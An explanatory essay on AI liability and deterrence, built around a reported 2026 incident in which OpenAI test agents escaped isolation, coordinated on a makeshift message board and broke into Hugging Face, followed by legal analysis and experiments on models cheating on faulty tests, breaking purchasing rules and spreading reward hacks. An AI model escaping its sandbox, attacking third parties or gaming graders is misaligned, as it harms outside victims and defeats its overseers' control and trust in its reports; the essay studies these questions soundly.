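# Does correcting a misbehaving AI model deter harm, and who should be liable?

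## What happens after an AI model causes harm, and what would count as deterrence?

When an AI model causes harm, the company that trained it usually corrects it. The company may patch a single fault, add a safeguard around the model, retrain it, return to an earlier version or withdraw it from use. Deterrence prevents an act because someone expects a penalty for it. A correction can stop a model from repeating a mistake without giving the people who built and supervised it a reason to take more care with the next model. In 2026, several American states sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over harm from its models. California's suit grew out of an incident that OpenAI, the victim and outside investigators have all described in published accounts.

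### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them on a test called ExploitGym as agents, programs that work through a long task without a person directing each step. An agent passes by breaking into a target program and bringing back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals to measure the most they could do. It had also tried to cut each agent off from the internet and the other agents. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident.

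Agents stuck on such tasks turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and found a way through the store to the internet. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that joined the attack. The three came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations outside OpenAI that study the risks of AI models. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automatic scorer. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed the scorer would disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.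 The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they called often unreliable.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models had attacked it. The intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They also advised users to replace their access tokens.

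### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had made one correction before the break-in. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package store. The security team blocked one route that agents had used, removed exposed credentials and, by 8 July, rebuilt the store. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and agents set up a new board by another method the same day. Another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what that meant.

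The corrections after the break-in went much further. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the attack. A week later it reported that it had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. By late August the company was also building stricter isolation for its tests. It now required automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at or above a set level of ability trained or took tests with tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. New training rewarded models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and taught them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement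 learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

### What California asks for

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

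The two sides agree on some of the facts. OpenAI has written that it ran the models with reduced safeguards, that some early signals should have prompted a faster response and that the incident "should never have occurred". The two sides disagree about whether the incident was foreseeable. OpenAI says it had tested its isolation and that the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. They also disagree about who noticed the incident. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face.

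OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

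Bonta brings the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies he seeks:

- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
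- restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained
- surrender of any profits from the alleged violations
- binding orders to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance

The size of the penalties depends on what a court counts as one violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, about the value of the free computing credits that Wijk and colleagues estimate they used for their short investigation. If it counted the 700 attacking agents, the total would be $3.5 million. If it counted each person whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

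### Four ways of preventing a repeat

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. A court can fine the driver, who then drives more carefully to avoid a second fine. This is specific deterrence, which works on the party punished. Other drivers who hear of the fine may also slow down, which is general deterrence. Impounding the car is incapacitation, because the driver can't repeat the offence in it even if he wants to. A driving course that makes him more attentive is rehabilitation, because it changes the disposition that led to the crash.

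One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the measure would work if nobody expected it. Impounding and the driving course would work just as well, but an unexpected fine prevents nothing until people begin to expect another.

By that test, OpenAI's corrections incapacitate or rehabilitate rather than deter. Encrypting the research model prevents that model from repeating the harm, and would have done so even if the decision had come without warning. Training a model to stop when a task is impossible changes the model's dispositions, if it works.

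| Correction | What changes | Example from the Hugging Face case | How it prevents a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | One fault in the model or its surroundings | Blocking one route that agents had used, 5 July | Incapacitation, for that route only |
| New safeguards | The limits and monitors around the model | Stricter isolation, monitoring of written reasoning | Incapacitation |
| Retraining | The model's dispositions | Rewards for stopping at a broken task | Rehabilitation |
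| Return to an earlier version | Which model people use | None reported | Rehabilitation, if the older version lacks the fault |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can run the model | Deactivating and encrypting the research model | Incapacitation |

Some of the agents expected the scorer to disqualify them, which is a penalty of sorts, and they responded by looking for ways to fool it. But people at OpenAI, not the agents, decided how to isolate the next test, and a correction gives those people a reason to act earlier only through the delay or expense it causes them. The rebuild in early July took about three days, and then the tests continued. A manager who expects that kind of interruption has little reason to pay for better isolation beforehand. But a manager who foresees the company's largest training run being held back might pay a good deal to avoid it.

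Even so, not all of that delay can count as a penalty for the break-in. OpenAI said it strengthened its safeguards because of both the break-in and the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. Any delay that Astra would have caused anyway has no deterrent effect, because OpenAI could not have avoided it by preventing the break-in.

California's remedies apply directly to the company. The civil penalties and the surrender of profits are the main deterrents. The court orders would restrain or reform OpenAI even if it had never feared them, though the prospect of such orders may also make a company more careful. Restitution mainly returns money to those who lost it. General deterrence depends largely on whether other developers accept Pusateri's complaint that OpenAI was singled out. If they expect to face the same suit after the same failure, a judgment against OpenAI gives them a reason to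 isolate their own tests better, but they learn very little about their own risk from it if they think OpenAI was unlucky in its prosecutor.

### Who could be made to pay

The law could in principle target the model itself, its developer, the deployer who uses it in a product or task, the user who gives it instructions, or the executives in charge. In the Hugging Face case, choosing a target was simple because OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and given the agents their tasks. Usually, different parties fill these roles. When a clinic buys a model to answer patients' messages, the clinic is the deployer and the patient is the user, and the developer may not know about either until something goes wrong.

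Plaintiffs have begun to sue executives as well as companies. Florida sued over ChatGPT's risks to the public on 1 June 2026, naming OpenAI's chief executive as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A private plaintiff did the same in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Nonprofits seek to stop the work of five developers in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

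The reason to make a company pay for harm is that some of the loss falls on people other than the company whose choices caused it. This is called external harm. A restaurant causes external harm if it saves money on a filter and blows grease onto the neighbours' washing. OpenAI caused external harm when Hugging Face's staff had to rebuild their machines. OpenAI's own delays were not external harm, and the company had a reason to avoid them even without legal liability.

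Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. A shopkeeper who mops up a spill within a minute or two owes nothing to a customer who slips before then, but one who leaves it all afternoon is probably liable. This is why the missed signals reported at the top of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) matter so much. OpenAI also found afterwards that its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It was already using monitors of this kind on many of its training runs, but not on this test. OpenAI can argue that it needed to measure the models without their usual restraints. That explains the weakened refusals better than the missing monitors, since staff can watch a test without making the model less capable.

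Strict liability makes a defendant pay for the harm it caused, no matter how careful it was. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbour's cracked wall even if he took every precaution. The rule is narrower for products, because the injured person must usually show a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning. Florida and Lines each plead negligence and strict liability, and a strict liability claim can survive a finding that OpenAI took reasonable care.

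Either rule deters less when the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages owed. Suppose an uninsured driver with $20,000 could cause a $500,000 injury, and new brakes for $1,000 would cut the chance of that crash by one percentage point. The brakes would reduce expected harm by $5,000 (0.01 × $500,000), but the driver can lose only the $20,000 he has, so they would save him just $200 (0.01 × $20,000). If he cares only about money, he will not buy them. A company likewise has too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. An AI model owns nothing, so the same brakes would save it $0.

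## Can an AI model itself be deterred?

A fine deters a driver from parking in a loading bay only if she knows that parking there is illegal, expects to be caught, wants to keep her money and could park somewhere else. Similarly, a penalty deters an AI model only if the model can tell which actions break the rule, predicts a penalty for them, acts to avoid that penalty and has a lawful alternative. The model doesn't have to feel anything, including fear.

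Because a model owns nothing, researchers have mostly tested it with threats of shutdown, an audit, rejected work or a low training score rather than financial penalties. Their experiments used small programming and purchasing tasks in which nobody could get hurt, so the results may not apply where someone could.

### Knowing the rule

Models that break a rule usually mention it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on 20 short programming tasks. Each task came with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but the faulty test required it to reject a well-known palindrome that contains commas. The instructions were to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but they also stated that a task counted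 as accepted when all the tests passed. A model cheated if it edited the tests or made its program satisfy the faulty one.

Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. The other five each cheated in 65% to 100% of their attempts, 467 times in all. In 97% of those cases the model recognised the conflict in its written reasoning, and in about a third it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

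Detecting a conflict between two instructions does not settle which one takes priority. When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction giving the specification priority, no model cheated in 280 further attempts, a far larger effect than any threat in the study had. They also stated in the instruction that reporting a faulty test was acceptable, which removed a reason to cheat as well as the ambiguity.

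### Weighing a penalty

Some models respond to the size of a penalty. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant, told them to keep costs down and gave them an environmental regulation about suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. When the prompt stated the regulation as a requirement without mentioning a penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it chose a certified supplier only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the rate returned to 100%.

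If "unlikely" means a 10% chance, the small fine costs $240 on average (0.10 × $2,400), a tenth of what the company saves by breaking the rule. If "likely" means 80%, the large fine costs $5,760 on average (0.80 × $7,200), more than twice the saving. This arithmetic fits Gemini's choices when the prompt mentioned a fine, but it can't explain why Gemini followed the rule when the prompt mentioned none. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini. More parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as the price of coming late. Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, followed the rule every time under the small fine.

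News of someone else's punishment also changed what some models did. With a softer wording of the regulation and the small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when the prompt added that another company had paid a fine. This looks like general deterrence, although the news may also have worked by making the rule seem serious. Pressure from an employee could have the opposite effect. Under the same conditions, when an employee claimed that the purchase was urgent, none of the twelve models chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time.

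In all of these tests, the fine would fall on the company. The models had instructions to save the company money, and the ones that responded to the fine were counting the company's costs. A law that fines companies can therefore influence what their models do, if the fine is large enough and the models have accurate information about it. The experiment doesn't show that a model would act to avoid a penalty imposed on the model itself.

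### Threats against the model

Models can predict how punishment affects people. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a model simulating residents of several countries produced less crime when the residents expected harsher punishment. Models can also write as if they feared punishment themselves. Ozer and Nti gave their seven models work dilemmas and asked whether they would take an improper shortcut. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when answering as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt asked them to assume human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation. Under that instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the shortcut 25% of the time without pressure and 65% of the time under a threat of shutdown.

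A model's answers about what it would do poorly predict what it does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 86% of its programming tasks. Threatening shutdown made almost no difference to cheating in those tasks. The three models that cheated in the main study did so 68% of the time without pressure and 67% of the time under the threat. Ozer and Nti used the threat as pressure to succeed, so a model that acted to avoid shutdown would probably have cheated more. Either these models had no tendency to avoid shutdown or they did not treat the threat as real. Criticism for repeated failure did raise cheating, to 86%.

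In half of the attempts, the model saw a notice that a human auditor would review every change it made to a file. The notice seemed to reduce cheating in the main study, but the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. The effect also differed greatly between models. The table includes Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Ozer and Nti added later.

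| Model | Cheating without the auditor notice | Cheating with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Monitoring can also backfire. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents into teams of three with a shared chat and told them not to discuss their tasks. They also told half of the teams that a human auditor would read the chat. Those teams broke the rule about twice as often as the others. Perhaps the agents saw the auditor as someone they could report a faulty test to.

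### What the grader rewards

There is better evidence that models respond to the score an automatic grader gives their work. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model also comes to act on its beliefs about the grader. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then did a programming task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

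The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two copies therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, on average, across 14 programming tests about style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Over the same training run, the models' response to authorities other than the grader changed little.

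Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a model can be deterred, because the two copies faced the same task and differed only in what they had learned to expect. But the developer, not a court, controls the grader. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to check its work also loses that reason when it expects no check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) points out that penalties in training can even teach a model to conceal a behaviour.

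### When another model is punished

Vaid's own experiments come closer to general deterrence, because they tested what agents do after seeing how a system treated a teammate's cheating. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test and were told not to cheat. Each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted. In most versions, the record also showed whether the system had accepted each submission.

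Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When the instructions said that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 44% of the model's agents cheated with no cheat in the record, and 96% cheated with one accepted cheat in the record. In a separate experiment, Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate who had cheated. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%, which was still higher than when agents had seen no cheat.

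Catching cheats before the system accepted them didn't stop cheating from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. One explanation is that the record showed agents how to cheat as well as showing that the cheat had been rejected. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat gave the agents a working example of how to pass it.

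Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted or rejected, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the share of agents that cheated from nearly two thirds to about a fifth. In another experiment, where the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time.

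Vaid did not punish the agents whose behaviour the experiments measured. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) punished agents in a simulated town and found no change in those agents' behaviour. However, they were testing their own product on a single model, and the one main offender was driven by its prompt.

### Whether a penalty reaches the next decision

The models in these experiments could have acted otherwise. Vaid's agents could stop and report the faulty test, and the models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's study stopped once the instructions were clear. But a penalty for one act may not affect a model's next choice, because a model usually starts a new conversation without any memory of earlier ones unless its developer or deployer supplies it.

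In another of Vaid's experiments, the effect of an experience faded quickly when a new agent took over. Agents first worked on a problem where they could see that a cheat had been accepted, then on a new problem with an empty record. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

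A penalty might be lost in the same way. If a court punished an agent, the same model could start its next task without any trace of the punishment. Someone, normally the deployer or the developer, would have to add the lesson to the model's instructions or train the model on it, so the penalty's effect would still depend on those people having a reason to act.

### The case for punishing a model anyway

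A court could also punish a model to influence the people behind it. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers this for cases where an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person has acted criminally. Abbott and Sarch begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases. They then imagine a similar program that buys necessities for student rooms. If it began to buy drugs and its developers could not reasonably have foreseen it, prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

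Peter Asaro, a critic of the idea, argues that punishment deters only those who can recognise that their own choices resemble the choices for which others were punished. Vaid's agents partly met this condition when they cheated less after reading about a penalised teammate. Abbott and Sarch, writing seven years earlier, accept that AI probably would not respond to punishment, but argue that punishing it could deter developers, owners and users. If a court destroys a program, which the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey call the "robot death penalty", its owner loses the income from it. Other owners then have a reason to avoid programs that might cause serious harm. A conviction could also express public condemnation, which might give victims a sense of vindication.

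Abbott and Sarch still conclude that the law should not punish AI. Convicting a program of a crime could encourage people to see it as a responsible being and to expect more of it than it can do. A program with legal duties might gradually gain rights, as corporations have. Punishing it could also harm innocent people who own or rely on it.

The deterrence argument has another weakness. If destroying a program deters harm because its owner loses money, a court can impose that loss on the owner directly and match it to the harm. Destroying the program costs the owner only what it is worth. An owner who was about to replace it would lose very little, even if the program had hurt many people.

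Abbott and Sarch would rather make a "Responsible Person" answer for each AI. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, or the developer if the authorities couldn't identify an owner, or the user if they could identify neither. The Responsible Person would have new legal duties and could face criminal penalties for neglecting them. Abbott and Sarch would also consider wider civil liability, which they generally prefer to criminal liability for harm by AI. Unlike a model, a responsible person or company can learn of the penalty in advance and has money or freedom to lose.

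### Damages against a model that owns nothing

Suppose a court orders a driverless car to pay $500,000 to someone it has injured. The car has no money, so the injured person collects nothing. The manufacturer is not the defendant, so it pays nothing, and the judgment gives it no reason to make the next car safer. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) calls damages against a machine without property "an empty formality" and warns that companies could use such machines to avoid liability.

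The law could make the car a legal person, as it does with corporations, and require it to have its own fund, but somebody has to supply the money. If the manufacturer puts in $100,000, the victim is still $400,000 short and the manufacturer has only $100,000 to lose. The fund would deter the car itself only if the car's software acted to protect the balance. None of the experiments above tested a model with its own money to lose.

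Chesterman would instead strengthen existing liability, with strict duties of oversight and a requirement to set aside money for possible harm. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can already attribute an AI's conduct to people and companies. Employers are liable for what their employees do at work, and a contract made by software can bind the company that uses it. In their view, these rules serve the same practical purpose as legal personhood without giving AI systems any moral standing.

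Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law currently treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. Courts have sometimes heard cases against objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828, but only to decide who could have the property when the owner was absent or unknown, not to hold the object responsible. Alexander and colleagues think that treating AI as an object will become harder to sustain as systems grow more autonomous, and that the law may eventually have to recognise some of them as persons.

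### Who the public blames

Some people want to punish AI systems even though they doubt that punishment would deter them. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on this from several fields. In studies by Lima and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish them, but most did not want to give the systems assets or independence. Participants also thought punishment was unlikely to prevent repeated harm or to work as retribution, and saw it mainly as a way to reform the system. In an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program divided a sum of money unfairly. People gave up some of their own share to reduce the program's, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

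The desire to blame a model could weaken deterrence if it reduced the blame on the company. For example, jurors who blamed a chatbot might award lower damages against its developer. In the studies that Ungless and colleagues review, people put some blame on AI systems but usually blamed a human more for the same act. That comparison does not show how much blame a company keeps when its AI causes the harm. Some of the researchers worry that blame will shift from people to machines. Rubel and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when companies use algorithms to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for. Ungless and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from its chatbot's answers to a customer, but the ruling made the airline as responsible for those answers as for anything else on its website.

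## If the only penalty is having to fix the model, why would a developer prevent harm?

A developer, unlike a model, has money to lose and can plan for its next release. Whether it spends money to prevent an incident depends on the cost of prevention and its own losses from the incident. If it only has to fix the model afterwards, other people bear most of the loss, and waiting for something to go wrong is often cheaper than preventing it.

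### When prevention is worth the money

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. A higher chance of conviction makes the offence less attractive, and so does a harsher punishment. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, uses similar reasoning for accidents. A precaution is efficient if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. A company that cares only about its own money makes the same comparison but counts only the losses it would bear itself. It prevents an incident if

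C < (p − q) × L

where C is the cost of prevention, p is the chance of an incident without it, q is the chance with it, and L is what an incident would cost the company. If L includes all of the harm, the company takes every precaution that is worth taking. If some of the harm falls on other people, it may skip one.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million to isolate its tests better, which would cut the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. An incident would cause $500 million of harm to others, and fixing the model afterwards would cost $15 million. If the developer pays only for the fix, better isolation reduces its expected costs by $1.2 million (0.08 × $15 million), far less than the $20 million price, so it doesn't invest. If it also pays for the harm, better isolation reduces its expected costs by $41.2 million (0.08 × $515 million), about twice the price, so it invests.

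Waiting is attractive partly because the developer pays for prevention every time but for a fix only when something goes wrong. Prevention would break even only if an incident cost the developer $250 million ($20 million ÷ 0.08), so even a $200 million fix, ten times the price of prevention, would not make prevention worthwhile.

Some harm is too expensive to prevent, even when the developer would have to pay for all the harm. If spending another $20 million would cut the remaining chance of an incident from 2% to 1%, it would save only $5.15 million in expected costs. Under Shavell's general condition, a company should keep spending on prevention until another dollar reduces expected harm by just a dollar.

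The developer also has to act on its own estimate of the risk. If its managers believe the chance of an incident is 1% when it is really 10%, they expect even perfect prevention to save at most $5.15 million, so they won't spend $20 million on it. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". If monitoring the other work would have been cheap, OpenAI more likely underestimated the danger than knowingly accepted it to save money. A larger penalty helps with that kind of mistake only if it makes managers look harder for risks.

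The $41.2 million applies under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that spends the $20 million on prevention pays only for the fix if an incident still happens, provided the court counts that spending as reasonable care. Its expected costs fall from $51.5 million to $0.3 million, a saving of $51.2 million, so it has an even stronger reason to take this precaution. But the court has to work out how much care was reasonable and how much the developer took, and the developer gains nothing from precautions the court can't observe.

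Negligence also gives a careful developer no reason to release fewer models. With prevention in place, each release still causes $10 million of external harm on average (0.02 × $500 million). A model that would earn $6 million after the cost of prevention would therefore cause more harm on average than it earns, but a developer that owes nothing for the harm would still release it. Strict liability would stop that release, but it can also discourage useful releases. August and Tunca's *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* finds that making software companies pay for users' losses is often inefficient.

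### Incidents that nobody traces to the developer

A developer pays only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the developer's model. Suppose this happens in one incident out of four, and the developer neither pays damages nor fixes anything in the other three. Prevention then lowers the developer's chance of paying by two percentage points instead of eight. That reduces the saving to $10.3 million, so the developer waits even though it is liable for all the harm.

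A court can make up for the missing cases by raising damages in the cases it hears. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2000) calculates these damages by dividing the harm by the probability that the defendant has to pay, which here gives $2 billion for each incident ($500 million ÷ 0.25). In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award more than the victim's loss only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. They contrast this with American law, which emphasised how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant was.

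The higher damages deter only a developer that can pay them. If a developer can pay at most $800 million, a $2 billion judgment deters it no more than an $800 million one.

| What the developer pays | Cost of a traced incident | Fall in the chance of paying | Saving from prevention | Does it spend $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fix only, every incident traced | $15 million | 8 points | $1.2 million | No |
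| The fix and full damages, every incident traced | $515 million | 8 points | $41.2 million | Yes |
| The fix and full damages, one incident in four traced | $515 million | 2 points | $10.3 million | No |
| The fix and four times the damages, one in four traced | $2,015 million | 2 points | $40.3 million | Yes |
| The same, but the developer can pay only $800 million | $800 million | 2 points | $16 million | No |

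Multiplying damages by four doesn't quite bring the saving back to $41.2 million, because the developer still pays for a fix only when someone traces the incident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that negligence makes a defendant's lack of money less of a problem, since a careful defendant owes no damages. Under negligence, the developer with $800 million would save $19.9 million instead of $16 million, still slightly less than the cost of prevention.

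Better detection would help more. If investigators traced one incident in two instead of one in four, prevention would save the developer $20.6 million with ordinary damages, just enough to justify it, and the developer could pay those damages in full. But improving detection costs more than raising a penalty, which a court can do almost for free. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few severely.

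But Becker also cited evidence from the United States that, for seven serious crimes including burglary and car theft, offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this means they like taking risks. Managers who like taking risks might likewise worry more about a likely fine than about a huge but improbable one. This evidence alone doesn't show that they would, because car thieves and companies make decisions very differently.

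A developer may also escape payment for an incident that everyone knows about. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and is equally likely to have run on any of four developers' models. Courts have traditionally made a defendant pay only if it was more than 50% likely to have caused the harm, as Shavell explains in his 2005 survey. None of the four developers would pay, so none would have a reason to prevent the next break-in. Some courts have instead made each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it was responsible.

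Lawsuits also leave a gap when each victim's loss is small. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs the victim $100 and a lawsuit would cost $200. The victim doesn't sue, even though a $1 precaution would almost always have prevented the accident. Similarly, a model could cost a million people $100 each, or $100 million in total, without any of them having a reason to sue alone.

### Releasing early and patching later

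Cheap repairs affect when a company releases a product as well as how carefully it builds it. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modelled a software company that chooses how early to release a buggy program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Once the company has written a patch, it can send it to every customer at almost no extra cost. A $1 million patch costs $100 per customer if the program has 10,000 customers, and 10 cents if it has 10 million. Repairing 10 million cars at $100 each would cost a carmaker $1 billion. The larger the market, the more a software company gains by releasing early and patching later.

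In the economic model, a monopolist releases its program later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, even though its customers have nowhere else to go. This is probably because a monopolist charges high prices and so has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a patch. Some customers would be better off with a buggier program sooner. But the software monopolist still releases more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods at comparable costs, and spends more on repairs later.

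Early release can also make bugs cheaper to find and give a product more time on the market before it goes out of date (August and Niculescu, 2013). August and Niculescu quote Microsoft's statement that user reports helped it remove more than half of the errors in Office XP with one update. A developer can learn about a chatbot's mistakes in the same way, but then its users are testing the model for it.

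Most people use AI models that run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can replace a faulty model for everyone at once. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) models software sold this way. The seller bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the program themselves, but it still does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them. It also makes more profit than the other seller. A company can therefore bear more of the cost of its failures and still become less cautious, if the same change makes selling the product more profitable. This doesn't necessarily mean that the seller fixes too little, since in some cases it leaves fewer defects than would be efficient.

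### When the victims are not customers

Customers can punish a company by refusing to buy from it, without going to court. Suppose the $500 million of harm would fall on the developer's customers and they knew exactly how risky each company's model was. Cutting the chance of an incident by eight percentage points would be worth $40 million to them, so the developer could spend $20 million on prevention and recover the money through higher prices. Shavell shows that when customers are perfectly informed, companies take the right amount of care even without liability.

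This no longer works if customers know only the average risk of all models. A developer that made its model safer could not charge more for it, because customers couldn't tell the difference. Every developer would then save the $20 million, and customers would pay less for all models. If customers also underestimated the average risk, they would buy too much.

Strangers have even less influence. Hugging Face could not have prevented the break-in by refusing to buy a ChatGPT subscription. Patients whose records are stored on a government server have no say in which models a developer tests. In Shavell's analysis, a company has no financial incentive to protect strangers unless the law makes it pay for harming them, even if its customers are well informed.

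Arora and colleagues' conclusion about monopolists therefore doesn't apply to harm to strangers. A bug that crashes a customer's program lowers what that customer will pay, so the company has a reason to delay the release or write a patch. But an agent that completes its owner's task by breaking into someone else's computer may be a better product to its owner, so a developer could release it far too early without losing sales.

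### Racing a competitor

Prevention often takes time, and the delay can cost a company more than the precaution itself. Suppose the $20 million of isolation work also delays a model's launch, which costs the developer $30 million in profit. Rivals gain $20 million of that because some customers buy from them instead. Nobody earns the other $10 million, because some customers go without a model for a while.

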